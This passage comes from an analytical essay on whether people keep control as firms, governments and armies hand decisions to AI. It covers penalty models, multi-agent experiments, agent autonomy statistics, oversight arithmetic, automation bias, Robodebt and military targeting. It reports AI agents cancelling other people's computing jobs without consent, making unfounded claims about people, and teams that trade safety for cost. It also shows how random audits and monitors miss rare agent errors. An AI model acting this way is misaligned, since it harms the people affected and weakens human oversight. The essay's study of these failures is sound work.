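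A penalty for dropping review can work even if the firms are impatient. If the penalty is above 3, a firm that drops review alone earns less than the 10 it gets by keeping it, so both firms keep it. A penalty of 2.5 would be too small, because a firm would still gain by dropping review alone.

Suppose that AI improves and a firm can earn 16 by being the only one to drop review, with the other figures unchanged. The penalty must now exceed 6. If inspectors catch one offender in five, the fine must be five times that penalty, so it must exceed 30, up from 15. Without a penalty, the firms' promises hold only if δ is at least 0.75. A fine that the regulator never raises will stop working as AI gets better.

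Somebody also has to set the penalty. In this example the firms should welcome it, since each earns 2 more if it binds them both, and their AI systems could help draft the rule. But if each firm earned 11 instead of 8 when both dropped review, they would prefer no penalty, and their loyal AI systems would help them lobby against the rule. The people who wanted review would be borrowers and loan officers, whose interests don't appear in the table. They would need a government that listened to them, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments will listen less as they depend more on automated firms for revenue.

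Suppose instead that the original earnings apply and only A's country has a penalty, set at 4. B drops review. A keeps it and earns 6, since dropping it would leave A with 4 after the penalty. If its government repealed the penalty, A would drop review and earn 8, so it has a reason to lobby for repeal, although both firms would be better off with a penalty in both countries.

A jurisdiction with a large market can partly solve this by applying its rules to anyone who serves its residents. The GDPR, for example, covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU. This protects A from B at home but not in other countries. It would do little about firms that trade mainly with one another, as in Critch's production web, or about rival armies, which don't need access to each other's markets.

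### Penalties in practice

In Narayanan and Kapoor's example of self-driving cars, the penalty was large enough that Cruise and Uber both lost out to the more cautious Waymo. Crashes are easy to see, and investigators can usually tell which company's car was involved. However, the authorities were penalising danger, not the absence of a driver. If AI review of loans became more accurate than human review, a regulator who punished only bad lending would give firms another reason to remove their loan officers.

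Aviation is closer to the two-firm example, because regulators require certain staff as well as safe results. Large passenger aircraft carry two pilots even though the autopilot does most of the flying. An airline would save money by using one pilot, but the rule applies to every airline, so none can gain an advantage that way. Passengers and pilots support the rule. An inspector can also check it by counting the people in the cockpit, whereas it is much harder to tell whether a loan officer is really thinking about a file.

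Social media companies face almost no penalty for harms that, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede, are very hard to trace to a product. The lending firm likewise faces almost no penalty for wrongly refusing people, although it loses money on bad loans, much as Cruise suffered for its failures.

The Hugging Face attack complicates the tool view's use of these cases, because OpenAI didn't take basic precautions despite the threat of embarrassment. After the attack, Kapoor and Narayanan called for legal liability, which is in effect a larger penalty than embarrassment.

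### When each agent does its own job

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one managing the project and eight writing code. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

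The researchers made these goals impossible to meet together, so every agent or team had to choose between safety and cost. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the software had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the safety goal. At $4,000 for each patient treated and $500 for each one sent home, that costs an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

Teams usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower with teams. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the team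 on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the code, and were less likely to test the finished software on real data or to fix a danger they found. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents, although the evidence for the news task was weaker. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and let it change anybody's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

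No agent had to disobey for this to happen. A programming agent that stays within its assigned module is doing what its manager asked. A team that misses more sepsis cases to save money isn't disobeying its user either, because the user asked it both to catch sepsis and to save money. The researchers treat the single agent's choice as the right one, which is reasonable when a missed case is fatal. They tested only Anthropic's models.

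Agents with different users are closer to the two-firm example. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in which several people share something scarce, such as a clinic's calendar. They compared one agent acting for everybody with a team of agents, one for each person.

In one setting, between four and sixteen researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent acting for everyone achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent when they could exchange messages and 7 per cent when they couldn't. Many agents in large teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without their consent,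 but Opus 5 agents never did.

Other failures had simpler causes. When personal assistants placed group food orders or booked trips, the agent that confirmed the order often hadn't yet received someone's request. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed attempts with a check that made the agent read its messages first. With the check, 73 per cent of the failed Opus 5 attempts succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when they were rerun without it. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from about 71 to 95 per cent, above the 84 per cent for a single agent.

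Agents that think alike can also interfere with one another. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between services and left some capacity unused. With two of the models, groups did markedly better when each agent received a different number than when all nine received the same one, even though the overall set of numbers was the same. Lenders that all used the same model might likewise crowd into the same loans and neglect the same customers.

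These experiments are only a partial test of the loyal-AI objection, since the agents weren't consistently loyal. According to an AI judge, an agent made an unfounded claim about someone in more than half of the personal assistant runs with Claude teams, though the researchers didn't check the judge's verdicts against human ones. Real firms and states also have courts, reputations and years to learn from mistakes. The simulated users couldn't step in when things went wrong, and nobody measured whether they lost influence over time. The results still count against Krier's hope that agents which serve their own users well will usually find the deal that suits everyone.

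The experiments also give Davidson some support, because the researchers could fix many of the failures easily. In the computing experiment, adding a lead agent to direct the others improved the Claude teams' results at every team size. But the researchers could appoint that agent and give it authority over the rest. Paliskara and colleagues note that systems that arise on their own may have no such lead. A regulator could take that role for lenders in one country, but rival states would first have to agree on who should lead them.

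## Who decides in firms that use AI agents

Nobody has counted how many firms have reached each of the lending firm's four steps. Surveys usually measure whether people have access to AI, and sometimes how much they use it, but a firm can use AI all day without giving it any authority. Surveys rarely cover what AI may do without anyone's approval, which matters most for control.

### Access, use and authority

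*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) notes that about half of American workers reported using AI in January 2026. That half could include an engineer who directs agents all day and a nurse who once asked a chatbot to shorten an email.

Access can spread without any decision by management. Lichtenberg (2025), in *The ‘shadow AI economy’ is booming*, describes a study that found workers at more than 90 per cent of companies using personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, while only 40 per cent of companies had official subscriptions. A manager who doesn't know that a chatbot drafted a report can't check the chatbot. Armstrong and Shah also saw vendors build AI into software that companies already used, which gave neither the companies nor their workers a choice about adopting it.

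A firm can use an AI model heavily while giving it very little authority. One technology company in Armstrong and Shah's study, which they call Zeta, uses a language model to read and sort each customer's question. Older scripted software then sends every customer with the same kind of question an identical answer, which the company has settled in advance. Zeta didn't want the model to write the replies because the company couldn't predict exactly what it would say.

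### From doing the work to supervising it

Armstrong and Shah of MIT led one of the closest studies of how large employers have used generative AI. Their group interviewed technical leaders, managers and workers at more than twenty companies in healthcare, finance and property, retail, and manufacturing, over roughly the first three years after ChatGPT appeared. Where companies used these tools, employees did less of the work themselves and spent more time overseeing it, much as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. For example, doctors corrected notes that software had drafted from a recording, and lawyers reviewed clauses that software had found.

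Agents appeared only near the end of the research, mostly in software development, customer service and administration. Armstrong and Shah regard them as an incremental step from robotic process automation, in which a script clicks through a routine task and a person handles the exceptions. But they also point out that a script follows steps written by a person, while an agent chooses its own steps toward an objective, which demands more of the person supervising it. That seems a bigger change than "incremental" suggests, because choosing the steps involves making many of the decisions.

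The study supports the tool view. Companies differed widely in how they used the same technology, and people stayed involved in most of what the researchers saw. It is weaker evidence about who had effective authority, because interviews can't show how often a supervisor overruled the software or whether the supervisor would have noticed a mistake. The companies were also established ones with large workforces, and such companies change slowly. Armstrong and Shah say a transformation might come from new competitors that organise work completely differently. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to work like this, and a study of established companies would miss the early stages of such a change.

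### How much freedom people give a coding agent

Software records can show what people do as well as what they report. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and with the interface other companies use to build Claude into their products.

Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models can't be the whole explanation. People seem to have given the agent longer jobs as they came to trust it. Anthropic calls the gap between what its models could do alone and what users let them do a "deployment overhang". If this gap is common, firms could hand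 over much more work without waiting for better AI.

Experienced users also approved fewer actions manually and interrupted more often. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions rose with experience from 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop checking each step and start watching for trouble. This is plausible, and watching for trouble is probably a better way to supervise many jobs. However, longer runs also give users more opportunities to interrupt.

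Comparing new and experienced users does not show whether individual users came to trust the agent more. People who disliked giving it freedom may have given up long before their 750th session, so the ones who remained would look more trusting even if nobody had changed. Claude Code also asks for approval of every action by default, so some of the difference may come from users finding the setting that turns this off. The longest runs did get longer over time, but this finding covers only about three months and a tiny share of use.

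Coding is also unusual because a programmer can test an agent's work and restore the previous version if it fails. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, is only slightly exaggerated, since software accounted for about half of the agents' activity outside Claude Code. Across that activity, a person appeared to be involved in 73 per cent of actions, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, as sending an email to a customer would be. Claude classified the actions and couldn't see everything that a customer's staff did, but the figures suggest that early in 2026 most agents had little authority to do anything that people couldn't undo.

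Anthropic's Economic Index, a recurring study of what people use Claude for, separates conversations in which someone hands over a whole task from those in which the person works through it with Claude. On the consumer app, the share of delegated conversations rose from 43 per cent in the first edition, in February 2025, to 49 per cent in August, then fell to 45 per cent in November. Among businesses that built Claude into their own software, it was 77 per cent in August. The gap between the consumer app and business software is much larger than any of the changes over time, partly because a company that connects Claude to its systems usually wants a finished result rather than a discussion.

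Delegating a task and giving up one's judgement can each happen without the other. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of AI assistants mentioned earlier, looked for conversations that might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, and were more common in personal matters such as relationships. Conversations with the potential for distortion became more common over time, and users gave higher ratings to those with more of it. The study measured potential harm in private use, so it can't show that managers are losing their judgement at work. But the ratings suggest that a firm may not find such problems by asking its staff whether they like the tool.

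### The most automated firms

AI laboratories have early access to the best models, plenty of computing power and staff who know how to use both. If people are losing control of any firms through automation, signs of this should appear early in these laboratories.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour (Fortune, 2026). This ratio measures intensity of use. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI adds up the time its agents spend running and converts it into eight-hour days, so an agent that runs all night and produces nothing useful still counts. In August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices. By November, when OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), the median was $2,400. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000.

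EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents finish a task without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The October rate varied widely by type of work. It was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

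This is a trend inside one firm over seven months, which makes it better evidence of change than most adoption figures. One weakness is that researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The improvement would look larger than it was if they learned to pick tasks that agents do well, and smaller if they started handing over harder work.

Agents may finish half of their tasks alone without deciding anything important. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes people deciding what needs doing and several agents each taking a bounded part of it. In September OpenAI said its agents had reached the level of a research intern, meaning they could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. By March 2028 it wants a system that could set its own research questions. The comparable change at the lending firm came when an agent began to draft the rules.

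Google DeepMind's figures suggest more human involvement. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), about 88 per cent of code changes in October still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code. Steering can mean anything from typing one sentence and accepting the result to rejecting three attempts and redesigning the fourth. An engineer who only types a sentence and accepts the result may have no more effective authority than a loan officer with two minutes per file.

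The remaining 12 per cent can't be compared with OpenAI's 46 per cent, because Google counted code changes and OpenAI counted research tasks that people had chosen to give to agents. A single month's figure also can't show whether people's share is shrinking. The October report found no significant acceleration in Google DeepMind's own progress. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) later reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The article describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which is compatible with people making the main choices. His claim is harder to reconcile with the finding of no acceleration, unless the change came very recently or the two statements are based on different measures.

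### How much one person can check

Suppose one person works 480 minutes a day and oversees ten AI agents that each take 160 actions a day. If she does nothing but review their 1,600 actions, she has 18 seconds for each. With 100 agents, she has 1.8 seconds. She could instead review a random 1 per cent of the 16,000 actions for three minutes each, which would fill her day.

If one action in 1,000 is wrong, the 100 agents make 16 mistakes a day. She finds one in her audit about every six days.

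| Agents | Actions a day | Seconds for each, if she looks at all of them | Share she can audit at 3 minutes each | Mistakes a day | Mistakes made for each one she finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,600 | 18 | 10% | 1.6 | 10 |
| 100 | 16,000 | 1.8 | 1% | 16 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 160,000 | 0.18 | 0.1% | 160 | 1,000 |

She always has time for 160 checks, so she finds a mistake about every six days whether the firm has ten agents or 1,000. She couldn't tell from her own work that the number of undetected mistakes had grown a hundredfold.

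The audit is still useful. If one action in 50 starts going wrong, she has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake on the first day, and would find about three a day on average. Random checks are good at showing that a system has become much worse, but they can't stop an individual mistake and will usually miss a rare one, however much damage it does.

She would do better to choose which actions to check. If 0.8 per cent of them were irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, that would be 128 a day. At three minutes each, she could check every one before it took effect and have an hour and a half left over. This is a strong argument for the selective oversight that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Such oversight depends on somebody, probably an AI system, sorting the actions correctly. It also depends on the irreversible share staying low, although firms will want agents to do more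 things that can't be undone, such as paying people and signing contracts. Harmless-looking actions can also add up. The lending firm's wrongful refusals can each be reversed, but they accumulate because nobody asks the firm to reverse them.

An AI monitor could also read everything. Armstrong and Shah mention that auditors, who used to examine a sample of a company's records, can now search all of them for anomalies. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of the mistakes among the 16,000 actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the sound ones. Each day it would flag about 14 real mistakes and 160 sound actions, slightly more than the supervisor has time to check. That is far more than one mistake every six days, but only one alarm in twelve would be genuine, and after a few weeks she might start to dismiss them quickly. She would also never see a mistake if the monitor made the same one as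 the agents.

Even at OpenAI's lower average of 3.1 agents per person, with each agent taking 160 actions a day, a researcher who set aside one hour for supervision would have about seven seconds for each of the 496 actions. Coding agents often act far more frequently than the once every three minutes assumed here. Nobody could check every action, so supervision depends on which actions people choose to check and how well they check them.

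### Whether people correct AI or defer to it

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. In an early experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and gave advice. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When it gave wrong advice, they followed it about two times in three, even though other instruments contradicted it.

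That was a simple aid and an unfamiliar task, but professionals do something similar with AI. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI recommendations on 44 job applications and varied how good the AI was. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort, spent less time on each application and judged the applicants less accurately than recruiters with the worse AI. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts the drop in effort, but in the model the boss checks less because doing so is in the boss's interest, whereas the recruiters relaxed so much that their decisions got worse.

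Knowing about AI's faults may not be enough to prevent this. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had all taken a course on using AI, and gave some of them chatbot advice with planted errors. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for doctors whose advice had no planted errors.

People can also trust software too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even after seeing the algorithm do better. In both cases, people are bad at telling when to overrule a machine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks and tended to appear where the AI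 alone did better than the people alone.

A firm could take this as a defensible reason to remove human reviewers, since a reviewer may add mistakes as well as cost if the AI makes better decisions than the staff. But the firm would then lose someone who might have noticed when the AI stopped being better, and experiments that last an afternoon can't measure the value of keeping that person.

They also can't show how years of supervising affect a person. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes a position paper in which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that repeated approval requests may dull people's attention and that long periods of automation may erode the skills they need to supervise. The paper, as described, doesn't measure either effect. According to Resilient Cyber, users of Claude Code approve 93 per cent of its permission requests,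 but that rate could be right if 93 per cent of the requests are sensible. To find out whether users are approving requests they should reject, somebody would have to insert harmful ones and count how many were approved.

Staff at one of Armstrong and Shah's companies, a large drug company, use AI to help assemble documents for regulators. A novice couldn't safely do this job with the tool, because only someone who knows the field can tell whether its output is right. Today's experienced staff learned by doing the work that the tool now does, so the company may have trouble replacing them.

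### Hiring, trading, prices and shareholder votes

People outside a firm often have the most trouble seeing what its software decided. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's systems and was rejected every time. One rejection came before two in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination, which the company denies. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because its software allegedly helped choose among applicants and did more than apply the employers' criteria. As in the SCHUFA case, the company had argued that its customers made the decisions. An applicant may never learn who decided if the software company and the employer can each say the other made the decision.

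Managers can also have trouble seeing how agents reach their results. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, write that most agents produce a final result without revealing the steps in between. They want "white box" agents that set out their sources, assumptions and uncertainties so that people can intervene along the way. They argue that coding agents are less opaque than most because programmers can read the source code. If these agents produced only finished programs, programmers could use the programs but couldn't understand or repair them. Agents in law and medicine are closer to that hypothetical case, because those professions have few public records of how experts reach a result. Speed also matters, because long waits turn collaboration into delegation at best, as they would with a colleague who left the room for twenty minutes after every question.

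A firm can lose a lot of money before its staff manage to stop a system that is visibly failing. In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software, with no AI in it, that sent out a flood of unintended orders. Staff had the authority to switch it off and badly wanted to, but they took about 45 minutes to work out how, and the firm lost more than $460 million in that time. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the servers where it was working, which made things worse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them.

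Petrol prices show how a firm can keep full control of its software while its customers lose out. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). Because owners didn't announce when they adopted pricing software, they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software. No owner needed to propose a higher price to a rival. Each could switch the software off or change its settings in a minute. But unlike the lenders in the two-firm example, the owners were better off when both automated, so they had no reason to want a rule against it.

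Changing the rule is harder for a firm that has bought its AI from another company. In the early days of generative AI, some of the companies in Armstrong and Shah's study built their own tools, partly to learn how the technology worked. Over time, most of them bought finished products instead and felt less pressure to develop deep expertise. Buying is usually cheaper, but a company that wants its AI to treat some customers differently may then have to ask its supplier, which has other customers and may refuse. Zeta can change one of its fixed replies the same day because it wrote them itself.

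AI has also begun to help the people who are supposed to oversee boards. Investment managers vote at thousands of shareholder meetings a year, on matters such as directors' pay, and many have long relied on advisory firms to tell them how to vote. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan's asset management business would stop using these firms for its American votes. Instead, an in-house AI system would analyse data from more than 3,000 company meetings and make recommendations to the portfolio managers, who would still decide. This may well be an improvement, since two advisory firms had dominated the business and many investors followed their advice without much thought. But a portfolio manager with hundreds of votes to cast in a few spring weeks is in much the same position as the loan officers at the approval step. If the lending firm's board signs rules that an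 AI agent drafted, and its shareholders re-elect the board on an AI system's advice, people will have approved both decisions, perhaps without examining either.

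## Who decides in governments and armies that use AI

A parent whom the tax office accuses of fraud can't switch to another tax office, the way a borrower can try another lender after a refusal. A government doesn't lose customers when it makes mistakes, so officials, courts, journalists and voters have to correct them. In Australia and the Netherlands this took years, even though the software was far simpler than today's AI agents.

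### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments. The Department of Human Services proposed it, according to a later public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, a method called income averaging.

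Suppose a student earned nothing for 13 fortnights, while correctly claiming benefits, and then earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Averaging gave her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden earnings while on benefits, and the software calculated a debt. Students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, as an expert who advised the inquiry explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

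Officials needed no technical skill to see what was wrong with this rule. Before Robodebt, staff had usually checked a discrepancy with the employer before claiming money back. The scheme cut out most of that work and left recipients to prove the software wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old. The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that it collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them.

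Ministers and senior officials could have stopped the scheme at any time. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method didn't fit the law, and newspapers were criticizing it by the end of 2016. Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled against averaging many times, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. But each ruling settled only one person's debt. The department kept sending letters to everyone else, and because it didn't appeal, no higher court examined the method.

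A recipient named Deanna Amato took the government to the Federal Court with the help of a legal aid office. The government conceded, and the court declared her debt unlawful in November 2019, almost three years after the public criticism began. In 2020 the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

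The Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to contain errors or fraud. NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021) reports that the model ran from April 2013 to July 2020 and gave people with low incomes higher scores. The model also flagged people without Dutch nationality more often.

The model did not stop anyone's benefit by itself. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, so on paper this was the same advice step as at the lending firm. But Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) found that nobody told these officials why an application had scored highly. They could look through the file for faults, and a long file often contains one, such as a missing signature. Under the law as the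 authority and the courts then read it, a small fault could cost a family a whole year's benefit.

The authority wrongly labelled more than 20,000 parents as fraudsters, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI has caused harm. One mother of three, then a student, received a bill for over €100,000 and spent nine years dealing with the consequences.

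It is hard to say how much of this harm the algorithm caused. A fraud team also investigated all the customers of certain childminding agencies at once, and the courts upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019. Without the algorithm, some families would have escaped attention, but many others would probably have had the same trouble.

In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of several hundred families, and Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, advised it to compensate them, but her superiors didn't follow the advice. A persistent lawyer for the parents, two members of parliament and reporters from *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws uncovered the rest, and the government resigned in January 2021. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service* later examined the House's own part in the affair.

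### Evidence for both sides

Supporters of the tool view can point out that people designed both systems, chose the harsh policies behind them and eventually ended the systems. In Australia, the software calculated exactly what officials wanted, so better alignment would have helped nobody. Both governments also took decisions back from the software, which counts against the idea that handing over a decision is irreversible.

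Kulveit and colleagues could answer that two rich democracies with independent courts and a free press took four to seven years to switch off two fairly crude programs. The victims had plenty of explicit influence in principle, since they could vote, appeal and complain, but little implicit influence, because neither state depended on their money or their work. People also made all the corrections. If AI systems had heard the appeals and summarised the complaints for ministers, the outcome would have depended on whether those systems treated 400,000 similar cases as a warning.

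The cases are better evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about control than for the full argument about disempowerment. The people in charge of Robodebt could easily have seen, stopped and changed its rule. They had no reason to, since the debts brought in money and the mistakes harmed other people.

### Does a human reviewer help?

Many governments respond to such scandals by requiring a person to oversee the algorithm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 of these policies. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement, for example by an official who understands the system. Green found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies make matters worse,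 because an agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, and then blame the official when something goes wrong.

The Dutch system would have satisfied a ban on fully automated decisions, since an official examined every flagged file.

Later research gives Green's conclusion mixed support. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The participants followed discriminatory advice about as often as fair advice. This agrees with the experiments on automation bias, and it suggests that the lending firm's officers in particular may not catch discriminatory advice.

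Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc got less gloomy results from three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. In one experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. This effect didn't appear when the researchers repeated the test on 1,345 civil servants shortly after the benefits scandal. They suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert. If so, officials can learn to oversee algorithms better, but in this case it took a scandal that did terrible harm, and nobody knows how long the alertness lasts.

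The best counterexample is a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of possible neglect. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues calculated in 2022 that if staff had followed the algorithm alone, the rates at which they sent Black and white children's cases for investigation would have differed by 20 per cent. Under the staff's actual decisions, the gap was 9 per cent. The staff had information about the family that the score left out, and they knew roughly what the algorithm could take into account. The Dutch officials, by contrast, had a score with no explanation. So a reviewer's value seems to depend heavily on having information that the software lacks, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict.

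Green wants institutions, rather than individual reviewers, to be mainly responsible for oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve this justification. That might well have stopped Robodebt. The royal commission found that the Cabinet approved the scheme without learning that it needed new legislation, and a public justification would have given outside lawyers a chance to point this out in 2015.

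### Governments with AI agents

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement, and promised tenders free of corruption. Diella had begun as an assistant that helped citizens obtain official documents online. The decree that created the post made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so formal authority stayed with him. The people who configure such a system can also still take bribes. That December, prosecutors had the head of the state agency that built Diella put under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders.

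The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that AI would help write and amend its laws, and expected this to speed up lawmaking by 70 per cent. The country's rulers still enact the laws. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini model draft safety regulations. The department's top lawyer told staff that it didn't need perfect rules and wanted "good enough". Officials would still review the drafts and the public could still comment, but they would start from a text that took twenty minutes to produce. If drafts arrive faster than experts can read them, the department will be in the same position as the lending firm's board when it signed rules that an agent had written.

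A less publicised project seems to have given more authority to a language model. Early in 2025 Elon Musk's DOGE had a software engineer write a program that used the model to find contracts the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica obtained the code. The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and the model sometimes put a contract's value at $34 million when it was $35,000. The program marked more than 2,000 contracts for possible cancellation, and the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them by June. The department said its staff reviewed the list. The engineer told ProPublica that nobody should run his code and simply follow its output.

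Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, began a trial in six states in January 2026 in which private companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments. A clinician has to confirm any refusal, but the companies earn a share of the money they save Medicare. This gives them a reason to hurry the clinicians and no comparable reason to look for wrongful refusals. In all these projects, a person can still say no to the AI, but nobody has published figures on how often that happens.

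### Human judgment over force

A 2023 US Defense Department directive requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A commander can do this by choosing where, when and against what kind of target to switch a weapon on, without approving each shot. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but some defensive systems that a person supervises are exempt because missiles arrive too fast for a person to respond to each one. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) notes that many weapons already have fully automated modes of attack.

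A person's approval can be nearly meaningless if they have too little time to decide. In March 2003 an American Patriot air defence system, which did not use modern AI, classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing the two airmen in the jet. With ten minutes, they might have found out what the aircraft was.

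Even when targets are chosen in advance, AI can suggest so many that people have less time to check each one. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, writes that AI tools let the Israeli military go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. If an analyst needed an hour to check a target properly, checking 50 a year would take about an hour a week, while checking 100 a day would take thirteen analysts working full time. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that an officer had spent about 20 seconds on each person picked out by a system called Lavender. The Israeli military disputes such accounts and says that analysts check each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the records are secret.

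Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, adds that careful review of every target might still not limit the total harm. The law of war weighs expected civilian deaths against military advantage one strike at a time. If AI finds a hundred times as many lawful targets, far more civilians can die even though every strike passes the test. An officer can decide every strike correctly and still have no say over the total number of deaths.

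### The dispute over Claude

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company said Claude wasn't reliable enough to wage war autonomously, and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI surveillance could do. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. The government then ordered its agencies to stop using Claude and named Anthropic a supply chain risk. A judge in San Francisco struck this down in August 2026. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another law, and Anthropic has asked for a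 rehearing.

The court record is unusually informative about who could control the model.

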